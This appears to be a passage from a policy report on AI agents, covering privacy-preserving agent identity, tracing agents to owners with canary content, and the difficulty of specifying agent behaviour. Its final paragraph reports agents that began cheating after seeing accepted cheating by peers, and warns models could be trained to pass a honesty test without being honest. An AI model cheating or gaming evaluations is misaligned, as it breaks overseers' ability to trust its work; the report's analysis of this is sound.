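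Flanagan replies to those who want identifiers for everything that a service often needs to know only what an agent may do. A shop can be assured of payment for the pump without learning Ana's name. However, Reddy and colleagues would require every agent in a chain to be able to determine who originally authorized the task. If that is Ana, each company that helps with her purchase could learn who she is. With a code that changes with each task and that only her payment service could link to her, investigators could still trace the purchase, while the other companies would learn much less about her.

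Another approach is to trace an agent to its owner only after something has gone wrong, without registering every agent in advance or exposing its owner's identity all the time. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes that investigators do this with canaries, distinctive pieces of content that the agent takes in and its vendor can recognize. The paper reports near-perfect detection when nobody tries to hide, and says that its more robust canaries also work against people who do. The method requires the vendor's cooperation, so it would be of little use against someone running an open model on their own computer. A government could also use it to find the owner of an agent that had done nothing wrong, unless the law limited who may request a trace.

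These designs would reduce the privacy risk but not remove it, since any system that can trace fraudulent payments can also trace legitimate ones that people want to keep private. The risk is easier to justify for payments, where banks already know their customers, than for reading public web pages, where most people have never had to identify themselves.

### How agents differ from earlier technologies

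AI agents change faster than the technologies in the earlier cases did, and much faster than the IETF usually finishes a standard. This is a much bigger problem for rules about behavior than for rules about identity and permissions. A developer can change how a model behaves with an update, but a payment service can enforce a €60 limit whatever model makes the request.

Few companies make the leading models, which could speed up adoption of a protection. If they agreed on one, they could deliver it to most users through software updates, as Apple, Google and Microsoft did with passkeys. But they could also reject a protection that cost them money, as Netscape and Microsoft did with the cookie rule. Having few developers also creates a risk, because a weakness in one popular model affects every agent that uses it.

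The biggest difference is that nobody can fully specify how an agent should behave. Researchers could state the security goals of TLS 1.3 precisely enough for a program to check them, but nobody has an equally exact definition of buying what Ana wants. Testing is the obvious substitute, but its results can depend on the setting. Vaid's agents kept the same model and the same rule against cheating when they moved from working alone to teams, yet most began to cheat once they saw an example of cheating that had been accepted. Vaid wants developers to test agents while they can see one another's graded work. A standards body could publish such a test, but developers might train their models to pass it without making them more honest in other situations.
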